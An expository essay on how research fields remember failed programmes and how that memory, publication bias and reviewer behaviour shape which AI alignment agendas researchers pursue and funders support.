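# How the Memory of Failed Research Programmes Shapes the Choice of AI Alignment Agendas

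## What counts as a failed research programme, and how a field remembers one

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. No single method does this reliably, so researchers pursue many lines of work at once. Some try to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, while others try to prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Each such line of work, with its own methods and aims, is an alignment agenda. Researchers decide which agendas to work on, and funders decide which to pay for, partly based on what they remember of earlier attempts.

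Research on single neurons is a recent case of a programme that its field remembered as a failure, at least partly wrongly. A neural network computes with many simple units called neurons, and an obvious way to understand the network is to find out what each neuron responds to. Most researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of these networks, came to believe that individual neurons were unreadable. Many of them moved to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active, readable features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. On a standard grammar task, they found that about a hundred ordinary neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour, and that neurons gave explanations as compact as the autoencoders' features did. Other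 work has also returned to neurons, including *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026).

A research programme is a series of studies that share core assumptions and methods and that people judge together over years. An agenda becomes a research programme if it lasts long enough. The programme is a more useful unit for judging failure than a single experiment, since one disappointing result doesn't make an agenda a failure.

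### Three things that people call failure

Sometimes a programme fails because somebody shows that it cannot work. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simple neural networks of their day. A network with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot compute "exclusive or", the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, however much data or computing power it has. But an impossibility proof covers only the systems that satisfy its assumptions, and a network with one more layer can compute exclusive or. Minsky and Papert also thought that extending perceptrons would be a "sterile" direction, but this was a judgement about research prospects that they had not proved.

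In other cases the approach is sound but fails because of a missing condition, something it needs and lacks. Copernicus's theory that the earth circles the sun implies that the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year. Astronomers saw no such shift for nearly three centuries after he published in 1543, but they kept the sun at the centre despite the failed prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts that the shift was there all along, and that by 1838 astronomers had telescopes and measuring techniques good enough to detect it. The missing condition was better telescopes. In machine learning, it may be computing power or data.

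People also leave a programme for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. Mendelian genetics disappeared from the Soviet Union in the mid-twentieth century because Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin's, gained control of biology there and persecuted the Mendelians. The philosopher Imre Lakatos cited this as an event that no theory of scientific reasoning could explain. He gave a milder example as well, in which certain schools of research on foreign aid fell into disrepute in English-speaking countries in the 1960s.

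Why a programme failed matters when somebody proposes the idea again. If an impossibility proof ended the programme, a funder should check whether the new proposal still satisfies the proof's assumptions. If the earlier researchers lacked a tool, the funder should find out whether anyone has it now. If they left because of politics or fashion, their leaving is hardly evidence about the idea. A funder who has heard only that the idea "failed" does not know which of these to look into.

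### Lakatos and Feyerabend on when to quit

This is easier to sort out afterwards than while a programme is running, when its members have to tell real decline from a few bad years. Lakatos gave the best-known account of how to do that.

In Lakatos's account, the scientists in a programme share a "hard core" of assumptions that they agree not to give up. Around it they keep a belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they change when a prediction fails. To predict a planet's path from Newton's laws, for example, an astronomer also needs the positions and masses of the planets. If a planet strays from that path, he can suppose that an unknown body is pulling on it and keep Newton's laws. Lakatos accepted that no single experiment can therefore refute a programme, and he judged programmes by how they changed over time. A programme is *progressive* as long as it keeps predicting new facts with some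 success. It is *degenerating* when its members only explain facts after they are discovered, whether by chance or through a rival programme's predictions. Lakatos had in mind successes like Edmond Halley's use of Newtonian mechanics to predict the return of a comet. His favourite example of degeneration was Marxism, since in his view Marxists had explained away each failed prediction without making new ones that came true.

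Several alignment agendas consist largely of mathematics and predict no facts of this kind, but Lakatos had a version of the test for such work. By that test, a theoretical programme degenerates when its members end up solving only problems they created while working on the original one. His example was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to show how evidence partly confirms a scientific theory. Carnap and his followers solved one technical sub-problem after another, and in Lakatos's view they ended up far from where they had started, writing papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a programme can look busy and successful to the people inside it. It also records that the common verdict at the time favoured Carnap, so the example is disputed.

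A degenerating programme can recover, however, as Lakatos himself insisted. In Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Paul Feyerabend argued that this makes it hard to judge programmes "in the long run". Such a standard has practical force only if it comes with a time limit, because otherwise nobody knows when to apply it. But any limit is arbitrary, since what looks like decline may be the start of a long advance. If it was right to wait until then, Feyerabend asked, why not wait a little longer? A standard with a time limit is therefore open to much the same complaint that Lakatos had made against people who drop a theory at its first failed test.

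Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraisal with advice. Saying that a programme is doing badly does not amount to telling anyone to leave it. A researcher may rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival overtakes it, so long as he does not deny its poor public record. Lakatos wrote that "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". He therefore held that rival sides must keep a public record of their successes and failures at all times.

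This seems a fair answer for the individual researcher. It is less useful to a funder, who has to decide which programmes to support. Lakatos also said that journals should refuse to publish papers by people who cling to a degenerating programme, and that research foundations should refuse to fund them. He granted that such decisions take common sense and may be controversial. But a programme with no money and no journals is unlikely to make the comeback he allowed for.

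The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one case as embarrassing for Lakatos's method. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, argued that the research programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that scores had risen massively from one generation to the next within the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the programme went from degenerating to leading. A foundation that had acted on Urbach's appraisal in 1974 would have stopped funding the programme well before its best evidence came in. According to the encyclopedia, Feyerabend's dilemma is still an open problem.

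So the debate doesn't establish when to abandon a research programme, though Lakatos's demand for an honest public record of each programme's successes and failures still stands. Few fields keep anything like that record, and their members mostly rely on a shared memory of how things went.

### Memory and record

The idea of collective memory owes most to the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs (1877–1945), whom *The Collective Memory Reader* (Olick, Vinitzky-Seroussi and Levy, 2011) introduces as the founder of social memory studies. In *The Collective Memory*, Halbwachs describes it as what still lives in the consciousness of the group that keeps it alive. In his account, individuals rather than a group mind do the remembering, as members of a group and with its help. In a research field, collective memory is what members believe about the field's past, whether or not the documents support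 it.

A field's memory differs from its record, which consists of papers, data, reports to funders and letters. Halbwachs wrote that a historian treats every fact as equally worth recording, while a group keeps only the events that affected it. He added that historians aim at one record for everybody, whereas there are as many collective memories as there are groups. The theorists and engineers in one field could therefore remember the same agenda quite differently without either lying. He also doubted that publishing a document does much to correct a memory. When the Duke of Saint-Simon's memoirs were published in the early nineteenth century, a few specialists studied them, but French society's picture of the age of Louis XIV stayed much the same. A careful account of why an approach failed may well have as little effect if it is published where only specialists look.

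The history of stomach ulcer research is an unusually well-studied example of a field's memory differing from the historical record. Around 1900 some doctors thought that bacteria caused stomach ulcers. Their successors dropped the idea and treated ulcers as a problem of acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it. As gastroenterologists and philosophers usually tell the story, a single study closed the question for a generation. In 1954 the American specialist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. His staining method later turned out to be unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria like *Helicobacter*.

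In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked this story with a digital textual analysis of the English-language literature on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's paper. They concluded that researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis already. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. One of them, Edward Rosenow, looked for the source of infection in the teeth and tonsils and recommended surgery to remove it, but this treatment proved dangerous and impractical. Meanwhile, doctors had success treating ulcers by reducing stomach acid, especially after surgeons learned to cut the nerve that controls its secretion. Palmer also cited a paper by two researchers who had reported spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned about the staining method.

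The study shows more clearly when the hypothesis was abandoned than why, and Palmer's result may still have helped to keep the subject closed after 1954. But the correction changes how a field should protect good ideas from being abandoned early. If Palmer's result ended interest in the hypothesis, fields should be wary of a single large negative study by an eminent researcher. If interest had nearly disappeared before he began, the danger lay in a string of poor early attempts and a rival theory that offered patients some relief. The ulcer case also combines two of the kinds of failure described above, since bacteriologists lacked a good way to find the right microbe and many doctors had a more useful theory to turn to.

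Memory of a failure can also change with the fortunes of the groups that hold it. Many AI researchers remembered Minsky and Papert's book on perceptrons as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Mikel Olazaran argues in *Social Studies of Science* that this "official history" became established because of the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that used explicit rules and symbols and needed to establish its legitimacy. Researchers rewrote the history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s, although Minsky and Papert's theorems had not changed.

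### Two errors, and a test of memory

A field that relies on its memory can make two kinds of error. *Premature abandonment* means dropping an approach that would have succeeded with more time, or under conditions that arose later. The doctors who gave up on bacteria made this error for some three decades. *Undue persistence* means continuing an approach after the evidence justified stopping, as Lakatos accused Carnap's school of doing.

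Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. Wu and O'Connor (2022) describe this trade-off for scientific communities in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* If everyone adheres to the same theory, nobody explores the alternatives, some of which may be better. But the mechanisms that preserve alternatives can also stop a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. Avoiding old mistakes is therefore only weak evidence that a field remembers its failures well, because a field that condemned every old idea would avoid them too.

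A fairer test counts both errors. Write *P*(A) for the chance of premature abandonment and *C*(A) for its cost, and *P*(U) and *C*(U) for the same quantities for undue persistence. The expected cost of a way of choosing is then

*L* = *P*(A) × *C*(A) + *P*(U) × *C*(U).

Memory helps if *L* is lower when people use it than when they judge the same proposals only on their present merits, and it distorts the choice if *L* is higher.

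A made-up example shows how much depends on what exactly people remember. Suppose a funder receives ten proposals that resemble an approach that once failed, and two of them would now work. A fruitless trial wastes one unit of money, and passing over a workable proposal loses the equivalent of *v* units. A funder who doesn't remember the failure, and has no other way to tell the proposals apart, tries all ten and wastes eight units. One who remembers only that the approach failed tries none and loses 2*v*, so this memory helps if *v* is below four and does harm if *v* is above it. Now suppose the funder also remembers why the approach failed, and can see that the missing condition has arrived for three of the ten, including the two that would work. She tries those three and wastes one unit. This is better than having no memory, and better than remembering only the failure whenever *v* is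 more than a half. Real reasons for failure are rarely so clear, but the ordering does not depend much on the exact numbers. When a workable approach is worth much more than a trial costs, as people presumably hope in alignment, a funder who remembers only that an approach failed stands to lose a lot.

Nobody can measure *L* directly for a real field, and one of the two errors is easier to detect than the other. Undue persistence leaves a record in papers and budgets, but premature abandonment comes to light only if somebody returns to the idea, as Warren and Marshall did. Often nobody does, because people stop sampling what first went badly and so never correct an estimate that was too low (the *hot stove effect*). A list of known mistakes will therefore tend to undercount good ideas that were abandoned early. Anecdotes tend to overrepresent them, because people retell the story of a dropped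 idea that later succeeded and hardly ever write about the many ideas a field was right to drop.

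## Which failures get written down

A team that drops an approach knows what it tried, what it never got round to trying, and whether it stopped because of the results or because the money ran out. Outsiders learn much less. The team may never write a paper. If it does, the paper may report a poor result without the cause, or explain the cause carefully but find hardly any readers. Someone who asks about the approach a few years later may hear only that people tried it and it didn't work.

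Nobody can count the papers that alignment researchers never wrote. Unpublished work is easier to count in medicine, where a register of clinical trials includes it. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2008 analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The analysis included 38 trials with positive results and 24 with negative ones. Researchers published 37 of the positive trials as positive, but only three of the negative trials as negative. They presented five more negative trials as positive. A doctor who relied on the journals would have seen 42 apparent successes and three failures from these 62 trials.

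Publication bias means that a study's chance of being published depends on its results. Journal editors are only partly to blame. According to several studies cited by Nissen and colleagues, much of the bias arises because researchers do not write up their null results. They may be responding to what journals reward, and a job talk built mainly on negative findings would be very unusual.

### How a false claim becomes a fact

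Nissen and colleagues built a mathematical model of how publication bias affects a field's beliefs. In the model, researchers repeatedly test a single claim that is either true or false. A test supports a false claim with probability α and fails to support a true one with probability β. Researchers publish all the supporting results but only a fraction ρ of the contrary ones.

Readers start with some degree of belief in the claim and update it by Bayes' rule after each published result. The odds of the claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A supporting result multiplies these odds by (1 − β)/α, and a contrary result multiplies them by β/(1 − α). The readers know both error rates, but they treat the published literature as if it were complete. The field accepts the claim as fact once their belief rises above an upper threshold, and rejects it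 once their belief falls below a lower one. Testing stops in either case.

Suppose α is 5% and β is 20%, the conventional values. Each supporting result then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16, and each contrary result divides them by a little under five. A hundred tests of a false claim will on average produce five supporting results and 95 contrary ones. If researchers publish everything, the odds collapse. But if they publish all five supporting results and only five of the contrary ones, the odds rise by a factor of more than 400. The odds stay roughly the same if they publish about nine of the contrary results.

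Chance makes this worse because a few lucky results early on can be enough to get a false claim accepted. With the same error rates, Nissen and colleagues found that many false claims became accepted when researchers published fewer than about 20 to 30% of the negative results, depending on how much evidence the field demanded. When tests are less accurate, a larger share has to be published to prevent this. In the antidepressant trials, negative studies were published at little more than a tenth of the rate of positive ones, well below the 20 to 30% range.

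In the model, demanding more evidence before accepting a claim helps only if researchers already publish enough of their contrary results. Where α was 25% and researchers published fewer than about 30% of contrary results, stricter thresholds made false claims more likely to become facts. A longer series of tests leaves less to luck, so belief follows the average direction of the published results, which in this case favours the false claim. When questionable research practices raise the true false-positive rate to 25% while readers assume 5%, false claims can become facts even if researchers publish everything.

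In another version of their model, Nissen and colleagues made contrary results easier to publish as a claim gained acceptance, and far fewer false claims came to be accepted as fact. This assumption seems realistic, because a negative result about something everybody believes is surprising, and editors like surprising results. For example, evolutionary ecologists once proposed that animals with more symmetrical bodies are more attractive to mates. The first papers all reported strong effects, and reports of no effect became more common only as the idea gained acceptance.

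### When the claim is that an approach does not work

Publication bias has the opposite effect when the claim is "this approach does not work". A failed project supports that claim, and researchers tend to leave failed projects unpublished. Under the model, we would therefore expect a field to be slow to recognise and abandon bad approaches, with new teams repeating failures that nobody told them about. Publication bias can't by itself explain why a field would abandon a good approach too early.

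Other parts of the model do carry over, and they help explain how a false verdict can survive. Testing stops when a claim becomes a fact, so once everyone agrees that an approach does not work, there are no contrary results for journals to publish or refuse. Nissen and colleagues also concede that real fields may need less certainty to discard a claim than to accept one, whereas their thresholds are symmetrical. True claims are rarely rejected in their model, but one or two unlucky results can be enough if belief starts just above the point of rejection. A new alignment agenda that most researchers already doubt is in about this position.

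Readers in the model also know how often a test gives the wrong answer, which readers of a failure report usually don't, so it matters a lot when a paper leaves out the cause. Suppose an approach that would work with better tools fails 80% of the time with the tools of the day, while an approach that cannot work fails 95% of the time. Three published failures are then weak evidence, and a reader who started at even odds should still give the approach about a 37% chance of being workable. If that reader instead believed the tools were good enough that a workable approach would fail only 20% of the time, the same three failures would lower the estimate to about 1%.

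Repeated failures can also mislead when they share a cause. The model treats each test as independent, but teams that lack the same necessary condition will all fail. Ten failures with too little computing power may be hardly more evidence against an approach than one. Bacteriologists looking for the cause of stomach ulcers would have learned little by repeating Palmer's study with the same unsuitable stain.

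Nissen and colleagues also give a reason to expect that some false claims will be corrected. Their model treats each claim separately for simplicity, but real claims depend on one another. Once a field accepts something false, contradictions with other accepted facts build up until somebody has to re-examine them, and a result that resolves such a conflict carries little of the usual stigma of a negative finding. Something like this happened with single neurons, which Arora and colleagues could compare directly with the sparse autoencoders that had replaced them. A wrong verdict is presumably most likely to be corrected this way when many other researchers build on the approach or compare their own work with it. A wrong verdict on an isolated theoretical agenda could stand for a long time without contradicting anything.

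### Criticism that few readers see

Even a published explanation of what went wrong may not reach the people who need it. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 3,000 critical letters, which are short papers published to criticise an earlier paper. The letters came from *Nature*, *Science*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and the *Physical Review* family of physics journals. These journals are prominent and their editors screen the letters, so this criticism was about as likely to be noticed as any.

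The researchers matched criticised papers with uncriticised ones from the same journal and field, of similar age and citation count when the letter appeared. Over the next three years, citation growth did not differ significantly between the two groups in *Nature*, *Science*, PNAS or *Physical Review Letters*. In the remaining physics journals the criticised papers did very slightly better, though the difference would not be significant under a stricter statistical test. Criticism also had no clear effect on how much the criticised authors published or how often their work was cited.

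The most likely explanation is that most readers never saw the letters. In the first years after a letter appeared, about 10% of the papers citing the criticised article also cited the letter if the article was in a general journal, and about 15% did if it was in a physics journal. These shares fell over time. Papers that cited both tended to be close in topic to the original article, which suggests that specialists knew about the criticism while people in neighbouring fields did not. Chen and colleagues read a sample of the letters to check whether they were weak, and found that most had substantial work behind them, such as partial replications or new data. They had no data on who had read the letters, so they could not rule out that many readers saw the criticism and were not persuaded.

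This fits Halbwachs's point about Saint-Simon's memoirs. It also suggests that funders and newcomers are most at risk in alignment, because they read across many agendas without having worked on any of them. But the comparison is loose. More than half of the letters came from physics, and a paper can deserve its citations for reasons the criticism does not address. Alignment researchers also do much of their arguing on forums, where an objection appears directly below the post and is harder to miss.

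The study also found that critical letters went disproportionately to papers that were already highly cited. In PNAS, the average criticised paper ranked above about two thirds of the journal's other papers by early citations. Chen and colleagues think that attention brings scrutiny, since more readers means more chances that one of them spots a problem. If so, a popular agenda that runs into trouble will probably get a public diagnosis, while one that fades before many people hear of it will get none.

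### The yearly reviews of alignment research

Alignment has no register of projects like the one for drug trials. Perhaps the nearest thing is a yearly "shallow review" of technical AI safety, which began in 2023. In the first one, the reviewers complained that the field had almost no common knowledge of what everyone was doing or of "what is abandoned and why". One of them added that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. They intended the review for people who wondered, among other things, what had become of an exciting idea they once heard about at a conference.

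The reviews have grown from about 200 links in 2023 to about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers about 70 agendas over the year to the end of November 2025. The reviewers searched for papers on AI alignment and safety, went through a year of forum posts, and asked about 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. An entry typically gives an agenda's aim, why it is supposed to help, some of the people involved, its funders, a guess at the number of staff, and links to critiques and recent results.

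The reviews also leave out a lot, as their compilers acknowledge. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry in 2025 and about one hour in 2024. They use only public information and concentrate on papers and blog posts rather than privately circulated documents or chat servers, where a frank account of why a project stopped might well be found. The reviews mostly catch work that is already clear enough to write a paper about. The compilers also found technical critiques rather rare, and thought they had probably missed many. Arb Research warns that a paper's or researcher's absence is not strong evidence against their relevance.

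However, an agenda that a review omits can easily look abandoned. The 2023 review listed an agenda called "social-instinct AGI", in which Steve Byrnes studies how the brain produces social and moral instincts. The 2024 review at first left it out, but the reviewers restored it after Byrnes commented that the work was continuing. In 2025 nearly the same description appeared under the name "Brainlike-AGI Safety". A reader who followed the agenda by name would have lost it twice in two years, although the work never stopped. The reviewers also rearrange their categories from year to year, which makes any agenda harder to trace.

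The reviews list work that has ended in a section called the Graveyard. The second edition's fundraising page on Manifund, *shallow review of ai safety 2024*, had promised to cover shutdowns as well as progress. In the published review (technicalities, Stag et al., 2024), the Graveyard consisted mostly of the names of organisations and staff, including the Future of Humanity Institute, the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a university laboratory, and a long list of people under the heading "Old-school OpenAI". The section contains almost nothing about whether their ideas had failed, although the entry for the agent foundations team includes a note that some of its members were continuing to work on alignment elsewhere.

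The entry for OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how much can be left out. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed only the team's name as defunct in its Graveyard section. A reader objected in the comments that, according to press reports, the company had dissolved the whole team and its leaders had left. One of those leaders, Jan Leike, had also said that OpenAI was not providing the computing power it had promised. A reviewer replied that another OpenAI team was doing related work and that the agenda was alive elsewhere in the field. The reader agreed about the agenda. The team had therefore ended, perhaps for lack of support, while work on its idea continued. The entry included none of this, so a funder who took it as a verdict on automated alignment research would have drawn the wrong lesson.

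The 2025 edition partly answers the original complaint. It is a much better guide to what people are working on, and Arb Research states that it also tracks "things which didn't pan out". Like the 2024 edition, it separates inactive work from organisations that are still active but published nothing that year. But its Graveyard still gives names without causes, such as "Half of FAIR", meaning Meta's AI research laboratory. When an agenda moves there, readers lose the account of its reasoning and critics that a live entry would have included. The review sometimes covers a failure more fully elsewhere. For example, it lists Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders among the company's outputs, but readers have to know about them already or go through the list to find them.

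The review now records part of what the field has abandoned, but very little about why. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers contacted people from most of the agendas they moved to the inactive lists, to check for outputs they might have missed. Those people were the most likely to know why the work had stopped, so the reviewers may have been able to learn the reasons from them.

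## How researchers and funders respond to other people's failures

People often learn that a project has ended but not why. Those doing similar work then have to decide whether to continue, and funders have to decide whether to keep paying them. The best evidence on how they decide comes from medicine, where economists have studied drug companies whose competitors failed, fields in which a journal retracted a paper, and experts who review grant proposals.

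### When a rival's drug fails

In the spring of 2018 the drug company Incyte announced that its new cancer drug had failed. The drug blocked an enzyme called IDO, and other companies were testing drugs that did the same. One of them, NewLink Genetics, stopped a melanoma trial and gave a competitor's failure as the reason. Bristol-Myers then pulled out of three trials of an IDO drug it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

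In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) describes this case and asks how common such reactions are. He followed about 10,600 projects between 1997 and 2014, each to develop one drug for one disease. All had reached phase II trials, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Only about 16% of phase II projects end in an approved drug, so companies have good reason to look for early signs of trouble.

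A rival's failure can affect a company's decision to continue its own drug project in two opposite ways. If the rival was working on the same disease, the company has one less competitor and would earn more if its drug worked. If the rival's drug acted on the body in the same way, the company's own drug looks less likely to work. To separate these effects, Krieger sorted failures by market, meaning the disease, and by technology, meaning the molecule a drug acts on and what it does to that molecule. A failure in the same market with a different technology changes only the competition, while a failure in a different market with the same technology changes only what the company knows about its technology.

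| The rival's failed drug | What changes for the company | Rate at which companies ended their own projects |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, different technology | Less competition | No significant change |
| Different disease, same technology | Lower chance of success | Up 17% |
| Same disease, same technology | Both | Up 109% |

These figures cover the two quarters after the news. On average, learning outweighed competition. Companies became clearly more likely to continue after a rival with a different technology dropped out, but only in markets with few competitors. When Krieger combined all failures, he found no effect, because failures in the same market with a different technology were much more common than the others.

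Companies ended only about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter. A rise of 109% takes that rate to about 2.5%, so companies still continued the great majority of projects.

Two drugs with the same technology might also fail at about the same time without either company learning from the other. Krieger has fairly good evidence against this explanation. Companies did not end more projects in the three quarters before a rival's announcement, and the results held when he looked only at young projects, most of which could not yet have finished their own phase II trials. He is less sure why failures in the same disease had so much more influence. They may be more informative, since doctors accept side effects for some diseases that they would not accept for others, or they may be easier to notice.

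The response also depended on what other evidence a company had or expected. Companies with a drug in phase III, the later stage of testing, did not react measurably to phase II failures, presumably because they trusted their own data more. When a drug with the same technology failed in a different disease, the rate of termination rose by more than 80% if few other companies were still testing that technology, but by between 7 and 16%, depending on the statistical controls, if many were. Krieger suggests that companies with many such rivals could expect more results soon, and may have taken the others' persistence as encouragement. An alignment agenda with only two or three teams is more vulnerable to being abandoned after one failure, because hardly anyone may be left whose later results could correct the first impression.

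Krieger roughly estimates that learning from rivals accounted for about 5% of all terminations and shifted more than $2 billion of research money. He can't say whether the companies were right to abandon the drugs, because nobody knows which ones would have worked. He also warns that the industry may try too few different approaches even if each company acts sensibly.

### Doubt or stigma

A drug company mainly wants to know whether its drug will work, while an academic also has to think about what colleagues will say. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang and his colleagues reported in *Science* that they had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The journal retracted the paper within a year, and investigators found fraud. South Korea cut its investment in stem cell research for five years, and some researchers elsewhere left the field. Yet in late 2007 a team at Harvard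 showed that some of the paper's lesser claims contained useful clues to other ways of producing such cells.

In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) measured how far this kind of damage spreads, starting from 1,104 retracted biomedical papers. For each one, an algorithm used subject keywords to find papers on the same topic published before the retraction. The researchers removed any that shared an author with the retracted paper, then compared the rest with the papers printed next to them in the same journal issues.

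Citations to the related papers fell by nearly 6% on average relative to their neighbours, and the gap widened over the following decade. The retracted papers themselves lost about 69% of their citations. In fields where the retracted results were plainly unusable, the number of new papers fell by about 27% relative to comparable fields, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fell by about 74%. The funding figure is hard to interpret because a grant counted only if it led to a paper in the field within three years. Researchers who used their grants in other fields would therefore lower the figure even if the NIH had not become less willing to fund the field.

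The decline may reflect justified doubts, if researchers had learned that the area was less promising than it looked. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of Jan-Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs, who faked results on transistors made from organic materials. Later work suggested that the effect he reported was impossible in those materials, so physicists were right to move on. Alternatively, researchers may have feared that staying in a field linked to a scandal would hurt their reputations. In that case they could have abandoned good ideas, as seems to have happened after Hwang.

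Some of the evidence fits either reading. Retractions for plagiarism or accidental double publication, which cast no doubt on the findings, did no measurable harm to related papers. Papers that a retracted article had cited gained about 6%, presumably because researchers who stayed in the field returned to older work that was still sound.

The evidence for stigma comes from two comparisons. When a paper was retracted and nobody could use its results any more, related papers lost about 8% of their citations if the cause was fraud, but none on average if it was an honest mistake. The results are equally false in both cases, so doubt about them alone doesn't explain the difference. The second comparison is between academics and company scientists, who have less to gain from academic standing. Both groups cut their citations to the retracted papers by about the same amount, but academics also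 cited the related papers about 5% less, while company scientists hardly changed how often they did.

Neither comparison is conclusive. Fraud may be a good reason to suspect other work in a field, since one cheat suggests that there may be others, or that honest methods weren't getting results. Company scientists may also differ from academics because they do more applied work. Azoulay and colleagues checked this by separating out papers that a patent had cited, as a sign of practical use. Academics had turned away only from the papers that no patent had cited, while company scientists hadn't turned away from either kind. The difference between academics and company scientists therefore holds for basic research, which made up more than 90% of the related papers. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that concern for status plays an important part, though they cannot say how large.

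The result for honest mistakes is mildly encouraging for alignment researchers considering publishing a negative result, because it suggests that they would do little damage to neighbouring projects. But the estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a loss of about 6%, and a retraction withdraws a claim of success, which is different from reporting that an approach did not work. Retractions are also unusually visible. The critical letters that Chen and colleagues studied had no clear effect even on the papers they criticised.

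### How reviewers treat bad news and unfamiliar ideas

Funders usually hear about an approach through experts, who may already have heard each other's opinions. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects experts' scores. They ran two experiments with the administrators of two real grant competitions at an American medical school, in which 369 evaluators produced 761 evaluations of 97 projects. Each evaluator first scored a proposal alone, on a scale of one to eight or one to nine. Most then saw a range of scores attributed to other reviewers and were allowed to revise their own. The researchers had made up these scores, so a proposal's quality could not explain whether an evaluator saw low or high ones.

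Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own lowered their scores by an average of 0.76 points, relative to evaluators who saw scores similar to their own. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points. This is the main evidence for the paper's claim that negative opinions carry more weight than positive ones.

The experiments establish that experts move towards each other's scores, but the evidence that they move further when those scores are lower is weaker than these averages suggest. Evaluators who had given a very high score could see only similar or lower ones, and those who had given a very low score could see only similar or higher ones. When Lane and colleagues kept only the middle scores, where evaluators could have seen either lower or higher ones, evaluators moved down by 0.63 points and up by 0.56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap widened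 again when they compared each evaluator's reactions across different proposals, but that analysis used only 305 evaluations.

The written comments in the second experiment do suggest that evaluators responded differently to lower scores. Those who saw lower scores tended to go back to the proposal and look for weaknesses they had missed, while those who saw similar or higher scores more often wrote that they were confident in their judgement or agreed with the others. Lane and colleagues also looked at 160 evaluations in which the invented scores happened to match other reviewers' real scores. Evaluators lowered their scores in a quarter of these cases and raised them in about 9%. Under the revised scores, four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other would have lost their places.

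Nobody tracked how the projects turned out, so the lower scores may have been the better ones. The reviewers also did not know who the others were, and the pressure to agree may be stronger in a small field where people know who holds which opinion.

An earlier experiment by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked at how experts treat unfamiliar ideas. The team randomly assigned 150 short proposals on a hormonal disease to 142 medical researchers, who each scored 15 of them from one to ten for likely impact without knowing who had written them. The team measured novelty by having a librarian give every proposal standard subject keywords, then calculating what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published medical literature.

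The expected score was about 2.7 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel. This estimate uses only the 689 evaluations for which the researchers had enough information to adjust for the applicants' records. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, and among the more conventional ones a little extra novelty raised the score. In an earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal by about seven places in a ranking of 150. The researchers could not assign novelty at random and had no independent measure of the proposals' quality, so very novel proposals may have been worse on average.

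A proposal to revive an old approach is not novel by this measure, since its keywords have appeared together before. The finding about expertise may matter more for such a proposal. Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it almost a point lower than those whose work was furthest away. The people closest to a revived approach presumably also remember its failure best, so a funder who consults them will probably hear a harsh verdict. That verdict may be correct, since Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that the close experts were protecting their own interests, and thought it more likely that they noticed real flaws that others missed.

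A rejection can also end the work. The 2012 version cites Chubin and Hackett's finding that 33% to 48% of natural scientists whose proposals a funder initially rejected stopped working on that line of research.

### The people who fund alignment research

Nobody appears to have measured any of these effects in alignment. Someone could compare grants to an agenda's remaining teams before and after a prominent negative result, much as Azoulay and colleagues did with NIH funding. But there have been few such results, and funders rarely publish the proposals they reject. Most of the public information is about who has the money and how they look for projects.

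The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It gave about $400 million to the field in 2025, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, which puts Longview Philanthropy at $60 million and Macroscopic at $30 million. Manifund has a lower figure for Coefficient Giving, about $324 million across 189 grants from its main AI fund, but also calls it the biggest funder "by far". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *two coefficient givings beat one twice as big*, argues that AI safety funding is too concentrated because Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder.

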